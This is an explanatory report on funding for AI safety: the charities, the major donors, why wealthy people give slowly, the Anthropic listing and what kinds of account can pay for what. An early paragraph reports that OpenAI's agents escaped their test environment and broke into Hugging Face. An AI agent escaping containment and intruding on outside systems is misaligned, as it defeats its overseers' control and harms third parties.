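# Giving to AI safety: what holds wealthy donors back, and how to judge the charities

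## AI safety charities and who pays for them

AI safety is the effort to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Most people in the field worry that someone might use a capable AI system to do great damage, for example by designing a pathogen, or that the systems themselves might act against their makers' intentions in ways nobody manages to stop. AI companies have their own safety teams, and several governments run institutes that test AI models. But a large part of the field consists of non-profit organisations that have little to sell and depend on donations.

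In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step) got out of the closed environment where OpenAI was testing them and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked two outside organisations to help work out what had happened. One was Redwood Research, a non-profit whose chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI with two researchers from METR, another non-profit, which measures what AI models can do. Redwood had received a grant of $36,566,000 in November 2025 from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field (TNW, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, 2026). Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that this kind of infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic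 support". He was talking about his own grantee, so pride may have influenced his judgement.

### What a donor can fund

A donor can choose among roughly five kinds of organisation, though many do more than one kind of work. Grant amounts are easier to find than budgets, so most of the sums below are what one funder gave an organisation, whose total budget may be larger.

Technical research groups work on the AI systems themselves. One of them, Redwood, pioneered AI control, meaning safety measures that should still hold if a model tries to get round them. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its latest support for Redwood at more than $70 million over two years. Most research groups are far smaller. Coefficient, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, lists $1,557,000 for the operating expenses of Timaeus, which studies how neural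 networks develop during training. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far is the $160 million it recently approved for Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that researches alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend.

Other organisations test models or build the tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that anyone can use to score a model. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) cites Cybench, which Percy Liang's group at Stanford University built with Coefficient's money. Developers and testers now use it to check a model's hacking ability before release. Epoch AI produces benchmarks and public data on how fast AI is progressing. Coefficient is renewing its support for Epoch AI with $68 million over three years, about $23 million a year. A younger testing group might need much less. Apollo Research,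 which examines models for dangerous behaviour, received $882,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2023, Apollo's first year.

Policy research gives governments facts and proposals. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University compiles data on AI investment, semiconductors and government policy. Open Philanthropy funded the center's founding in 2019 with $55 million over five years.

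Advocacy groups try to persuade the public and legislators directly. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) runs campaigns such as Protect What's Human, has published a Pro-Human AI Declaration, and grades AI companies in an AI Safety Index. Its finances are unusual because of one very large gift in 2021, discussed below. The Survival and Flourishing Fund made a gift of more ordinary size in 2023, when it gave $250,000 to the Campaign for Responsible AI.

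The last kind is field-building, which brings people into AI safety and prepares them to work in it. BlueDot Impact runs online courses and had trained more than 4,500 people by October 2025, according to Coefficient. Field-building can be cheap. The old Open Philanthropy list includes $140,382 for ML4Good's bootcamps and $461,069 for Training for Good's operating costs and a fellowship in European technology policy.

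AI safety charities have no typical budget. Up to about 2024, the median Open Philanthropy grant for AI safety was around $257,000 and the mean was $1.67 million, because a few very large grants raised the mean. The spread has widened since. Coefficient says it made most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million in 2026 alone, though that category includes biosecurity as well as AI.

### Four terms for judging a gift

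Suppose a charity spends $400,000 a year teaching an AI safety course to 100 people, or $4,000 a student. Another $30,000 would pay for 20 more students, rather than the seven or eight calculated from that average, because the charity already has a curriculum and an office and needs only one more tutor, who can teach that many. The *marginal gift*, meaning the next money the charity receives, therefore pays for teaching at $1,500 a student.

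The next consideration is the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened without the gift. If 12 of the 20 students would have taken a similar course elsewhere, the gift added 8 students at $3,750 each. If another funder would have paid for the tutor anyway, the gift added no students, but it left that funder with $30,000 for something else.

The charity may also have enough good applicants for only two extra groups this year. In that case, its *room for more funding* is $60,000, and a third $30,000 would sit in the bank.

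Teaching students is only a means to the donor's goal of making AI less dangerous. The charity's *theory of change* is the chain of steps that is supposed to lead there: people take the course, some of them go into research or policy, some of those produce work that developers or governments adopt, and that work prevents harm. People drop out at every step, and the last step is the hardest to measure.

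Global health funders use the same ideas but can measure more of their results. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, describes a $10 million grant for contraceptives made on the advice of GiveWell, a group that ranks health programmes by cost-effectiveness. GiveWell expects the grant to provide about 920,000 couple-years of protection that nobody would otherwise have provided, at about $11 each. Reid acknowledges that more money lowers the marginal cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's grants, but says there is still plenty of room for more funding. AI safety has no unit like the couple-year, so funders who apply the same reasoning there have to use much less certain estimates.

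A donation to an AI safety charity can sometimes allow it to accept more money from other funders, because many charities want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. When an outsider gives such a charity $1, it can accept roughly $1 more from Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Coefficient Giving's grants. Partly for this reason, Coefficient claimed in October 2025 that it could usually point outside donors to AI safety gifts two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' own marginal grant in the field. The estimate is Coefficient's own and comes from an article inviting donors to work with it. Coefficient has roughly tripled its spending since then, and it is unclear whether the estimate still holds.

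### Who pays

The table lists the main philanthropic funders as of August 2026. It covers only their AI safety work, as far as that can be separated from their other work.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker, mainly with the money of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | $400M | $1bn |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors, with some funds of its own | $60M | $350M (estimate) |
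| OpenAI Foundation | Non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M (estimate) |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Swiss non-profit that also invests for profit | $30M | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant rounds with Jaan Tallinn's money | $35M | $30M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M (estimate) |
| Manifund | Public platform where regrantors, people with a budget from a donor, choose projects | $6M | $6M (estimate) |
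| Long-Term Future Fund | Small grants, mostly to individuals and new projects | about $3M a year (estimate) | no separate figure |

Some of these figures are much more reliable than others. Longview's figure for 2026 is double the growth in the total on its website between January and June, which was about $177 million. Manifund's is double its half-year figure of about $3 million. The OpenAI Foundation has announced plans to spend at least $1 billion this year on all its causes, and the $250 million is a guess at the share for AI safety. The Long-Term Future Fund has not published a payout report for a long time. Macroscopic's $100 million comes from a job advertisement, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $30 million is the midpoint of its announced range of $20 million to $40 million.

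Coefficient Giving reports $168 million for AI safety in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and more than $1 billion on track for 2026, with $352 million in August alone. Its 2025 figure covers technical safety, security and field-building, whereas the $400 million in the table's largest row is the sum of published grants from two of its funds, so the two figures use different definitions of the field. The 2026 figure consists of commitments, and some of the grants run for two or three years, so the charities will spend a good part of the money later. This probably explains why the 2026 totals don't add up. Berger told Smith that Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion across all causes that year, but $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations, more than $1 billion for AI safety and more than $150 million for biosecurity already exceed that.

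The sum of the table's rows is only approximate, because some funds pass money to others. Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have both given to the Long-Term Future Fund, which regrants the money. In 2022 about 40 per cent of the Long-Term Future Fund's income came from Open Philanthropy. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which is not in the table, makes some of its grants through Manifund. These overlaps look small beside the totals. The rows sum to about $540 million for 2025 and $1.75 billion for 2026, and Coefficient's share falls from nearly three-quarters to a little under three-fifths.

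The table leaves out government funding. Published awards include about $159 million from the UK's AI Security Institute and $74 million from ARIA, a British research agency. The table also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Nobody outside the companies has a good current figure for that spending.

Philanthropy against climate change received $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, which Coefficient Giving estimated was about 20 times as much as AI safety received in 2024. If climate giving has stayed level, it is somewhere between five and nine times AI safety giving in 2026.

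### How the field came to depend on a few people

AI safety had very little funding before 2015. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the field to two small institutes, one of them the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, then shifted its focus to the dangers of such AI in 2005. A small group of private donors kept the field going, and the investor Peter Thiel was MIRI's lead donor.

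Elon Musk raised the scale of giving to AI safety in 2015 when he gave $10 million to FLI. The institute passed much of it on, and Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders* records $7 million in grants to 37 projects that year. At about the same time, FLI received $1 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former journalist who runs the couple's philanthropy. Moskovitz and Tuna, rather than Musk, became the field's regular funders.

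Through Open Philanthropy, they gave a little over $1 million to technical AI safety in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. The total jumped to $43 million in 2017, but $30 million of that was a single grant to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, and that the couple moved the stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025 so that any large return would go to philanthropy. By then they had given away more than $4 billion, most of it outside AI, with global health the largest share. About $21 billion remained, roughly half of it already in their foundation. That could fund the whole field at its 2026 level for years, which helps to explain why so many charities plan around the couple's giving.

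Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the other steady donor. He has paid for most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund since it began in 2019. In 2023 the fund gave about $30 million to AI safety, compared with Open Philanthropy's $46 million. Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) named Moskovitz and Tallinn as examples of people who fund research into whether AI could threaten humanity, though by then the gap between their giving had grown very wide.

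The largest single gift was in cryptocurrency. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave FLI tokens then worth about $665 million, more than every funder in the table gave in 2025. He also gave MIRI $4 million that year. The FTX Future Fund, funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave about $32 million for AI safety in 2022 before the exchange collapsed.

Longterm Wiki estimates that Open Philanthropy has provided about 60 per cent of outside funding for AI safety over the years, which roughly fits the table. With a share that large, one grantmaker's mistakes affect the whole field. Coefficient Giving has acknowledged that it was slow to see that better AI models had made technical safety research more worthwhile, and said it was glad that a small independent fund had been paying for some of that work in the meantime. It now advises more than 20 individual donors. Olson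 (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects shares in Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

### Why critics count more

The best-known outside count comes from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who thinks much of the field exists to spread fear. Fortune (2025) reported her argument that a few donors fund hundreds of groups that want strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to it. She named Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried, and estimated their combined spending at more than $1 billion. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI at the time, used her research to argue that public distrust of AI is manufactured. Open Philanthropy disputed this account.

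Her totals have changed a good deal. Two early summaries came to $500 million and $883 million. In a post on X, preserved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, she explained that both had left out FLI's $665 million and that the true figures were closer to $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. In October 2026 her total was about $2.9 billion, counting both past and projected money.

Funders' own numbers account for most of that last figure, though it looks far too high next to $540 million for 2025. Coefficient's commitments for 2024 to 2026 come to about $1.5 billion. Buterin's gift brings the sum to about $2.2 billion, and Longview's two years in the table bring it to $2.6 billion, before counting Tallinn, FTX or anything Open Philanthropy gave earlier. This is a rough reconstruction, and she may have reached her total another way. Her total is plausible, but readers would be wrong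 to take it as money that activists have already spent. Part of it is a projection. Buterin's gift is counted at the tokens' price on the day, regardless of what they later sold for, and FLI can spend it over many years and also works on nuclear weapons and biotechnology. Much of the rest pays for laboratory research, benchmarks and courses, which have little to do with lobbying for a halt.

Even for one funder in one year, the total depends heavily on what counts as AI safety spending. Longterm Wiki puts Open Philanthropy's 2024 spending on AI safety at about $50 million, while the funder's own figure is $168 million.

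A report by the Bull Moose Project gives a larger figure than Weiss-Blatt's. It claims that a network around Coefficient has already spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion, according to a New York Post article quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. Pixel Envy calls the presentation deceptive, which seems right. Coefficient has given away about $7 billion in its history across all causes, and a large part of that went to fighting malaria and other diseases, so a total of $5.9 billion for AI safety probably includes grants to other causes.

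## Why wealthy people give to AI safety late, little or not at all

Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn would stand out in any field, because most very rich people give away only a small part of their wealth each year. American households with more than $500 million gave about 1.2 per cent of their assets in both 2017 and 2023, according to the Bridgespan Group, a non-profit that advises donors and charities. Its co-founder Jeffrey Bradach tries to explain these figures in *Slow Philanthropy*, and adds in a shorter version for Stanford Social Innovation Review that these fortunes grew by roughly 9 per cent a year or more over the same period. At those rates, a household with $1 billion gains $90 million in a year, gives away $12 million and ends up $78 million richer.

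Rich people give little to AI safety partly because they give little to anything. The evidence for this is much better than the evidence for most of what people say about AI safety in particular.

### Promises and estates

In 2010 Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett began asking billionaires to promise at least half of their wealth to charity, during their lives or in their wills. By the end of 2024 this Giving Pledge had 244 signatories. The Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning think tank, found that fewer than half of the signatories who had died had kept the promise, and that among the living only Laura and John Arnold had. Bradach, who relays these results, warns that estates are mostly private and that the count may miss grants that donors have committed but not yet paid. Most signatories are still alive and have time to give, so the data show that pledgers are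 slow but not how much they will eventually give.

Tax records show that much of the giving by wealthy Americans happens at death. Charities receive about 20 per cent of the value of American estates worth $50 million or more. Only about half of those estates leave anything to charity, so the ones that do must leave about 40 per cent on average. In estate-tax returns from 2007, charitable bequests from estates above $100 million averaged roughly 100 times what the person had given per year over the previous five years. The comparison misses money that some of these people had moved into foundations earlier, but the gap is still very large.

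An observer of the field once suggested to Bridgespan the simpler explanation that billionaires would rather be billionaires. That may well be true of many in the half who leave nothing to charity, but it fits the other half less well, since they wanted charities to have a large share of their money and still kept it until they died. A university can wait thirty years for a bequest, but a donor who expects dangerous AI systems within ten years can't rely on a will to fund AI safety.

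### What slows down a willing donor

Fear of getting it wrong comes up in almost every account. Bradach says an investor with ten holdings may be delighted if two do very well and three do badly, but donors rarely look at their grants that way. One donor told Bridgespan, "I don't want my philanthropy to be wasted". Another said that people who are used to being the smartest in the room are afraid of being judged. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *What Billionaires and Their Advisers Say Keeps Them From Giving More* (2024) contains similar accounts. In it, Piyush Tantia of the behavioural research group ideas42 says that the richest donors deliberate far more than ordinary ones, and that $100,000 doesn't feel trivial to them even if they earn it back in minutes. All this evidence is testimony, mostly from advisers and from donors willing to talk about giving, but it is consistent across people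 in different positions.

Frightened donors add controls to their giving. Bradach describes major donors who insist on approving expenditures as small as $10,000, though most spend no more than a day a week on philanthropy. He also tells of a couple, known for their rigour, who asked a Bridgespan adviser what should happen to their money if their plane crashed. The husband had to ask his wife whom their current will put in charge of giving it away, though billions of dollars might have depended on the answer. Their ordinary grants probably didn't need all the checking they got.

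Bridgespan accepts some of the blame. In its early years it told clients that philanthropy was hard work and needed a careful strategy, and Bradach now thinks this made cautious people more cautious. It now advises clients to get started and learn by doing. An advisory firm has little to gain from admitting that its advice caused delay, so the admission is some of the more convincing evidence in the essay.

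The evidence that wealth managers hold back giving is weaker. They usually earn fees on the assets they manage, so every gift reduces their income, and they tend to know more about tax than about charities. The 1,200 leading American advisers managed $6.1 trillion in 2025, more than twice as much as ten years earlier. But Bradach says only that the industry may slow giving, and he doesn't compare donors who have such advisers with donors who don't.

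Newly rich people also receive many requests for money. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for research on wild animals, told the Associated Press in a story carried by WFTV that once word gets out about a soon-to-be billionaire, everyone with a phone number "will just be knocking down their door". Allardice and Goldberg (2026), in *AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists*, write that some people react by going back to work and letting the moment pass, while others give to the first credible organisation with a good pitch. Nick Allardice heads GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, and David Goldberg founded Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs give. Both would like some of the new money. This obstacle is plausible, but nobody seems to have counted the requests or measured their effect, so the evidence for it is the word of fundraisers.

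Better information about charities may not lead donors to give more. The Hewlett Foundation spent eight years trying to build a market in such information, then gave up because it concluded that donors wanted to do their own research and make their own decisions. Donors also tell Bridgespan that charities couldn't handle much more money, though research on the large unrestricted gifts of MacKenzie Scott and the Ballmer Group suggests that many can. That research covers charities in general, and a five-person AI safety group may have more trouble hiring.

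### Money that waits in donor-advised funds

A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity, often a charity that an investment firm set up. The donor puts in money or shares, takes the tax deduction at once and recommends grants later. American accounts held about $325 billion in 2024, and no law sets a deadline for paying any of it out.

Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, called donor-advised funds a scandal in *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a July 2026 Asterisk debate with Coefficient's Alexander Berger. Reich argued that the donor already has the tax benefit and the sponsor of the account earns fees for as long as the money stays there. Berger was less troubled because, as he understood it, the funds pay out around 20 per cent of their assets a year. Bradach puts the payout at about 25 per cent, compared with about 7 per cent for private foundations. Allardice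 and Goldberg cite a similar figure for the funds as evidence that the money isn't moving.

The average payout rate can look high even if many accounts are idle. Suppose the accounts hold $100 in January, and another $25 arrives during the year and goes straight to charities. The usual measure divides the year's grants by the previous year's assets, so the payout rate is 25 per cent, though none of the original $100 has moved. Some of the grants also go from one donor-advised fund to another. Sponsors don't publish figures for each account, so outsiders can't tell how many are idle. The claim that donor-advised funds as a whole keep money from reaching charities is poorly supported, but many accounts could easily be idle.

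Bradach also thinks that much of the money would have stayed in private hands without donor-advised funds. Donors find it easier to commit money to charity than to choose the charities, and the fund lets them make the two decisions separately. Goldberg's organisation, Founders Pledge, relies on this separation. More than 2,200 entrepreneurs have promised it part of their companies' shares, usually through a donor-advised fund. They have pledged $12.9 billion, of which more than $1.7 billion has reached non-profits. Since his organisation depends on these funds, Goldberg's complaint is about how people use them.

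### Obstacles particular to AI safety

People who work in AI safety offer many reasons why wealthy outsiders don't give to it. No survey seems to exist of wealthy people who considered giving and declined, so the best available test of these reasons is to compare AI safety with other causes.

It probably matters less than people think that donors to AI safety can't meet the people they save or see the harm they prevent. GiveWell recommends charities whose beneficiaries are easy to picture and whose results researchers have measured, yet more than half of the $2.6 billion it has directed came from Tuna and Moskovitz. That is about as concentrated as AI safety funding. Climate philanthropy prevents harm that is mostly distant and hard to trace to any one gift, and it still receives far more money than AI safety. Slow feedback does discourage donors. Most of Bridgespan's clients ask after about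 ten years whether they have had any real impact, and many then cut back their giving for a while. But this happens across philanthropy, so it can't explain why AI safety receives so much less than climate.

Another explanation is that laypeople can't check the technical claims. Moskovitz, Tallinn and Buterin all made their fortunes in software or cryptocurrency. That could be because only technical people feel able to judge the claims, or because technical people heard about the problem first. AI company employees can judge the research for themselves, so their giving over the next few years should help test this explanation.

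Doubt about whether the danger is real may also stop some wealthy people from giving. Berger was sceptical of the focus on AI when he joined what is now Coefficient Giving to work on global health, according to TNW, though he now thinks the early grants have aged well. If the head of the largest funder needed years of exposure to change his mind, a busy investor may well remain unconvinced. Unlike the other obstacles, doubt may be a good reason not to give. Researchers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, and a donor who has thought about it and disagrees with the field isn't just putting off a decision.

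The best-supported explanation is the lack of familiar institutions. Historically, about 80 per cent of the largest American gifts have gone to universities, hospitals and similar institutions, even though most major donors say they want social change. Bradach also found that, excluding gifts to higher education and gifts from MacKenzie Scott, the number of publicly reported gifts of $10 million or more fell by 6 per cent between 2015–2017 and 2023–2025, and their value fell by 14 per cent. Apollo Research and Resolution are too young to have old alumni or a wing to name after a donor. Any new charity has this problem, but it affects AI safety more because nearly all of the field's charities are new.

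Embarrassment is harder to assess because the evidence is almost entirely anecdotal. Some people find it odd to worry about machines turning on their makers, so a donor might prefer to tell friends about a gift to a hospital. Bradach has seen public criticism lead some donors to give less, but his examples concern inequality and race. The political attacks on AI safety funders by Weiss-Blatt and Sacks could have the same effect, though no donor appears to have said publicly that they gave less because of them.

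The last explanation is that AI safety's link with effective altruism puts donors off. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find out where money and time do the most good, and it has supplied many of AI safety's donors and staff. Sam Bankman-Fried was one of its main backers before he received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud at FTX. The damage to the movement's reputation is well documented. An effect on giving is much harder to find, because funding for AI safety has risen several times over since FTX collapsed. But most of the increase came from existing donors, and the totals wouldn't show whether the scandal had deterred new ones.

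Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs the giving platform Giving What We Can, told Spear's that effective altruism had regained some momentum. More than 60 current and former Anthropic employees have signed the platform's pledge to give away a tenth. That is few for a company that now employs 5,300 people, though early employees may hold a disproportionate share of the stock.

### The Anthropic listing

Anthropic's employees face few of these special obstacles. They understand the technology, many of them joined because they took its dangers seriously, and some already know the charities. If they still give slowly, the general obstacles are probably the cause.

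Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. At the listing price of $83 a share, the pledge is worth $112 billion, or $16 billion each. Spear's valued the same pledge at $86.8 billion earlier in the year, using Forbes' estimates of the founders' wealth. The $25 billion difference came entirely from the share price.

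Other money will come from Anthropic's employees. When an employee gives vested shares to charity, the company adds non-voting shares. It adds one share for each share given by employees whose offer letters came on or after 17 May 2024, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*. For longer-serving employees it adds three, so a gift of $1 million becomes $4 million.

These gifts have already begun. Anthropic booked a $2 billion expense to match shares that employees donated in August alone. The employees themselves gave about $670 million that month if every donor had the three-for-one match, or $2 billion if every donor had the one-for-one match. The gifts are evidence at least of commitment, which Ben Morton Wright, a philanthropy consultant, had found lacking before the listing. He told Spear's that he was "not seeing hard evidence of billions being committed"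 to big problems. How much of the August money has reached a working charity is unknown.

Anthropic has also put 5 per cent of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. The table lists the main sums. The figures for the pledges and the fund come from a TechCrunch estimate based on a share price of about $95, as reported in UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*.

| Source | Approximate value | Status |
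|---|---|---|
| Employees' gifts in August 2026, with the match | $2.7bn to $4bn | Given, perhaps partly to donor-advised funds |
| Employees' pledges made before 30 September, with the match | $76bn | Pledged; may include the August gifts |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $80bn | Set aside, but the company still owns it |
| Founders' 80 per cent | $112bn | Promised in public |

It would be wrong to add up the rows, because the founders are also employees and the employee pledges may include some of their shares. TechCrunch's total of $156 billion combines the employees' row with the fund, which accounts for a little over half. The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund* describes the fund as a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. The fund's first announced commitment is $200 million to study how AI affects workers, which isn't AI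 safety as most of the field understands it.

Like the Giving Pledge, the founders' promise is public and probably sincere, but nobody has disclosed a contract that a charity could enforce. The employees' pledges also depend on people keeping them. The match makes this more likely, because an employee who never gives the shares never gets the company's contribution. Bradach argues that donors usually lose nothing by delaying, but here delay could forfeit three-quarters of the gift. However, an employee can satisfy the match by moving shares into a donor-advised fund, and after that the match gives them no reason to pass the money on to charities quickly. Nan Ransohoff, who leads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe, expects Anthropic's employees to have up to $60 billion in such funds after the listing.

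Many employees also can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 because of a lock-up, which restricts insiders for a period after a listing. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* explains that employees could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35 per cent after the first quarterly results. To sell more after that, they need a trading plan, a written instruction that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Many must wait 60 days after making the plan before they can sell. Someone with 100,000 shares, worth $8.3 million at the listing price, could sell only $830,000 worth on the first day.

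According to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, the biggest single release of locked-up shares, up to 3 billion, comes after the results for the first quarter of 2027 or 180 days after the prospectus, whichever is earlier, so by mid-May at the latest. If an AI safety charity hears nothing from Anthropic's staff this winter, that doesn't necessarily mean they have changed their minds about giving.

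### How much may come

Most people quote the estimate in Ransohoff's *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026). She valued the OpenAI Foundation's 26 per cent stake in OpenAI at about $220 billion and added what Anthropic's founders and employees might give, for a total of roughly $370 billion. She assumed that donors would pay out 10 per cent of this each year, or $37 billion. Spear's gives her upper figure as $100 billion a year. The Economist's estimate of $430 billion, also reported in Spear's, covers all the charitable money that the two companies' listings could release, so it is comparable with Ransohoff's $370 billion total rather than her $37 billion a year.

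In the Asterisk debate, Berger thought about $400 billion in assets and a 10 per cent payout were reasonable rough numbers, but stressed that both depend on the value of two volatile companies. Reich thought the estimate might be far too high, because wealthy people have tended to give only 1 to 1.5 per cent a year even when pressed to give more. He thought it might also be too low, because people who expect AI to bring abundance within ten or twenty years have a strong reason to spend before then, while money can still do some good.

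Reich's comparison is not like for like, because his 1 to 1.5 per cent is a share of everything rich people own, while Ransohoff's 10 per cent is a share of money already meant for charity. Ransohoff's figure looks ordinary next to the 7 per cent that foundations pay out and the 20 to 25 per cent for donor-advised funds, which are fairer comparisons. The doubtful step comes earlier, when a founder or an employee has to turn an intention to give into a gift.

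A pessimistic version of Ransohoff's sum shows how much depends on this. If the OpenAI Foundation pays out 5 per cent of its stake, the legal minimum if it becomes a private foundation, as Berger suspects it will, it would give $11 billion a year. If Anthropic's people give away only 1.2 per cent a year of the remaining $150 billion, they would add $1.8 billion. That rate is harsh, since the $150 billion includes only money they intend to give. The total would be about $13 billion a year, roughly a third of Ransohoff's figure. Even this is generous for the near future, since the OpenAI Foundation's announced spending for 2026 is at least $1 billion, less than half a per cent of its stake.

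Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026), written by an adviser to donors, expresses doubt that AI money will be as transformative as people hope. It recalls similar excitement about the Giving Pledge, then donor-advised funds, then MacKenzie Scott. Adam Nash, on the other hand, told the Associated Press that people in AI "are giving now". He runs Daffy, which provides donor-advised funds to Anthropic's employees, so he sees the money come in but also has a business interest in it.

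None of these estimates gives a share for AI safety. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that organisations linked to effective altruism and AI safety research will receive substantial donations, but effective altruists also give heavily to global health and animal welfare. Even a small share would be a lot of money for AI safety. One-twentieth of Ransohoff's $37 billion is $1.85 billion, a little more than the main philanthropic funders together expect to give to the field in 2026. There may not be enough experienced grantmakers to spend that much well.

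### What each kind of account can pay for

American tax law rewards some ways of giving but restricts how the money can be used. These restrictions matter more for AI safety than for most causes, because many people in the field think legislation would reduce the danger more than research would.

| Where the money goes | Tax deduction | Minimum payout | Lobbying | Elections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
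| Straight to a charity | Yes | None | Allowed up to a limit | No support for candidates |
| Donor-advised fund | Yes, at once | None | Can support charities that lobby; sponsors seldom allow a grant meant for lobbying | None |
| Private foundation | Yes, at once | About 5 per cent a year | General support for charities that lobby, but no grants meant for lobbying | No support for candidates |
| Social welfare organisation, or 501(c)(4) | No | None | Unlimited | Some, if it isn't the main activity |
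| Donor's own money, or a company the donor owns | Only for what reaches a charity | None | Unlimited | Yes, with caps on gifts to candidates |

Charities can lobby more than many donors assume. Under a formula that most charities can choose, one with a budget of $2 million may spend $250,000 a year on lobbying. The most any charity may spend under this formula is $1 million a year. Publishing research on a bill doesn't normally count as lobbying if the analysis is balanced and open to everyone, so policy research groups can do most of their work with tax-deductible donations.

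A donor-advised fund also can't make grants to individuals. This matters for AI safety because some of the field's smallest and earliest grants go to individual researchers. A donor can get around this by recommending a grant to a charity that chooses and pays such researchers, as the Long-Term Future Fund does.

Donors can't take money back out of a donor-advised fund. An Anthropic employee who puts all their spare shares into one this year, and decides next year that the best use of the money is a lobbying campaign or a candidate, will have to find other money. Employees who keep some shares for politics give up the tax deduction on them and probably the company's match, which applies to gifts to charity and, for an early employee, adds three shares for every one given. The people who know most about AI therefore have a strong financial reason to fund research and education instead of politics.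 Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is the kind of company that could lawfully pay for lobbying, but Anthropic has barred it from lobbying and from political gifts.

Britain has looser rules on political campaigning. A charity in England and Wales may campaign for a change in the law as long as the campaign serves its charitable purpose and isn't the only thing the charity ever does. There is no spending cap, and a British foundation may make a grant for such a campaign. As in the United States, charities may not support parties or candidates. A British charity with a budget of £2 million could spend £1 million in one year pressing Parliament for an AI bill, while an American charity of similar size could spend no more than $250,000 on lobbying.

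## Deciding whether and when to give to AI safety

Donors who want to do the most good often compare causes by scale, neglect and tractability. Scale is the size of the harm, neglect is how little money already goes to preventing it, and tractability is how much of it extra money would prevent. Giving What We Can's *Beneficial artificial intelligence* uses these headings to present AI safety to ordinary donors, and argues that the cause is fairly neglected and that funding can lead to progress.

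A donor can combine all this in one calculation. Suppose a problem will kill a million people, and 1 per cent more spending on it would save 1,000 of them. If the world spends $100 million on the problem, the extra 1 per cent costs $1 million, or $1,000 a life. If the world already spends $1 billion, the same 1 per cent costs $10 million, or $10,000 a life. This is why people who argue for AI safety care so much about how little money it receives.

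Malaria prevention is a good cause to compare with AI safety because researchers have measured its results so well. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them children under five in sub-Saharan Africa. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) estimates that the grants it directed between 2022 and 2024 saved a life for every $4,000 spent on preventive medicine and every $5,500 spent on bed nets. Giving What We Can's *We should’ve done it in 1955* puts GiveWell's average at $5,000. At that price, $1 million saves about 200 lives. The next million may save fewer, because GiveWell lowered its bar for grants this year from eight times its benchmark to six. A grant that just meets the new bar achieves a quarter less per dollar than one that just met the old bar.

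### Two guesses decide the comparison

Nobody can count the lives that AI safety work has saved, so a donor has to guess how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe and how much of that danger a given amount of money would remove. Suppose the chance is 10 per cent, a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, and $1 billion removes 1 per cent of the danger. Then $1 billion saves 8 million lives on average, at $125 each. The table repeats this calculation for other guesses.

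| Chance of catastrophe | $1bn removes 1% of the danger | $1bn removes 0.1% | $1bn removes 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $125 a life | $1,250 | $12,500 |
| 1% | $1,250 | $12,500 | $125,000 |
| 0.1% | $12,500 | $125,000 | $1,250,000 |

AI safety beats malaria prevention in three of the nine cells, and the best figure is 10,000 times better than the worst. To match $5,000 a life, $1 billion has to save 200,000 lives on average, or one in every 40,000 people alive. That means cutting the risk of catastrophe by one part in 4,000 if the risk is 10 per cent, or by one part in 400 if it is 1 per cent.

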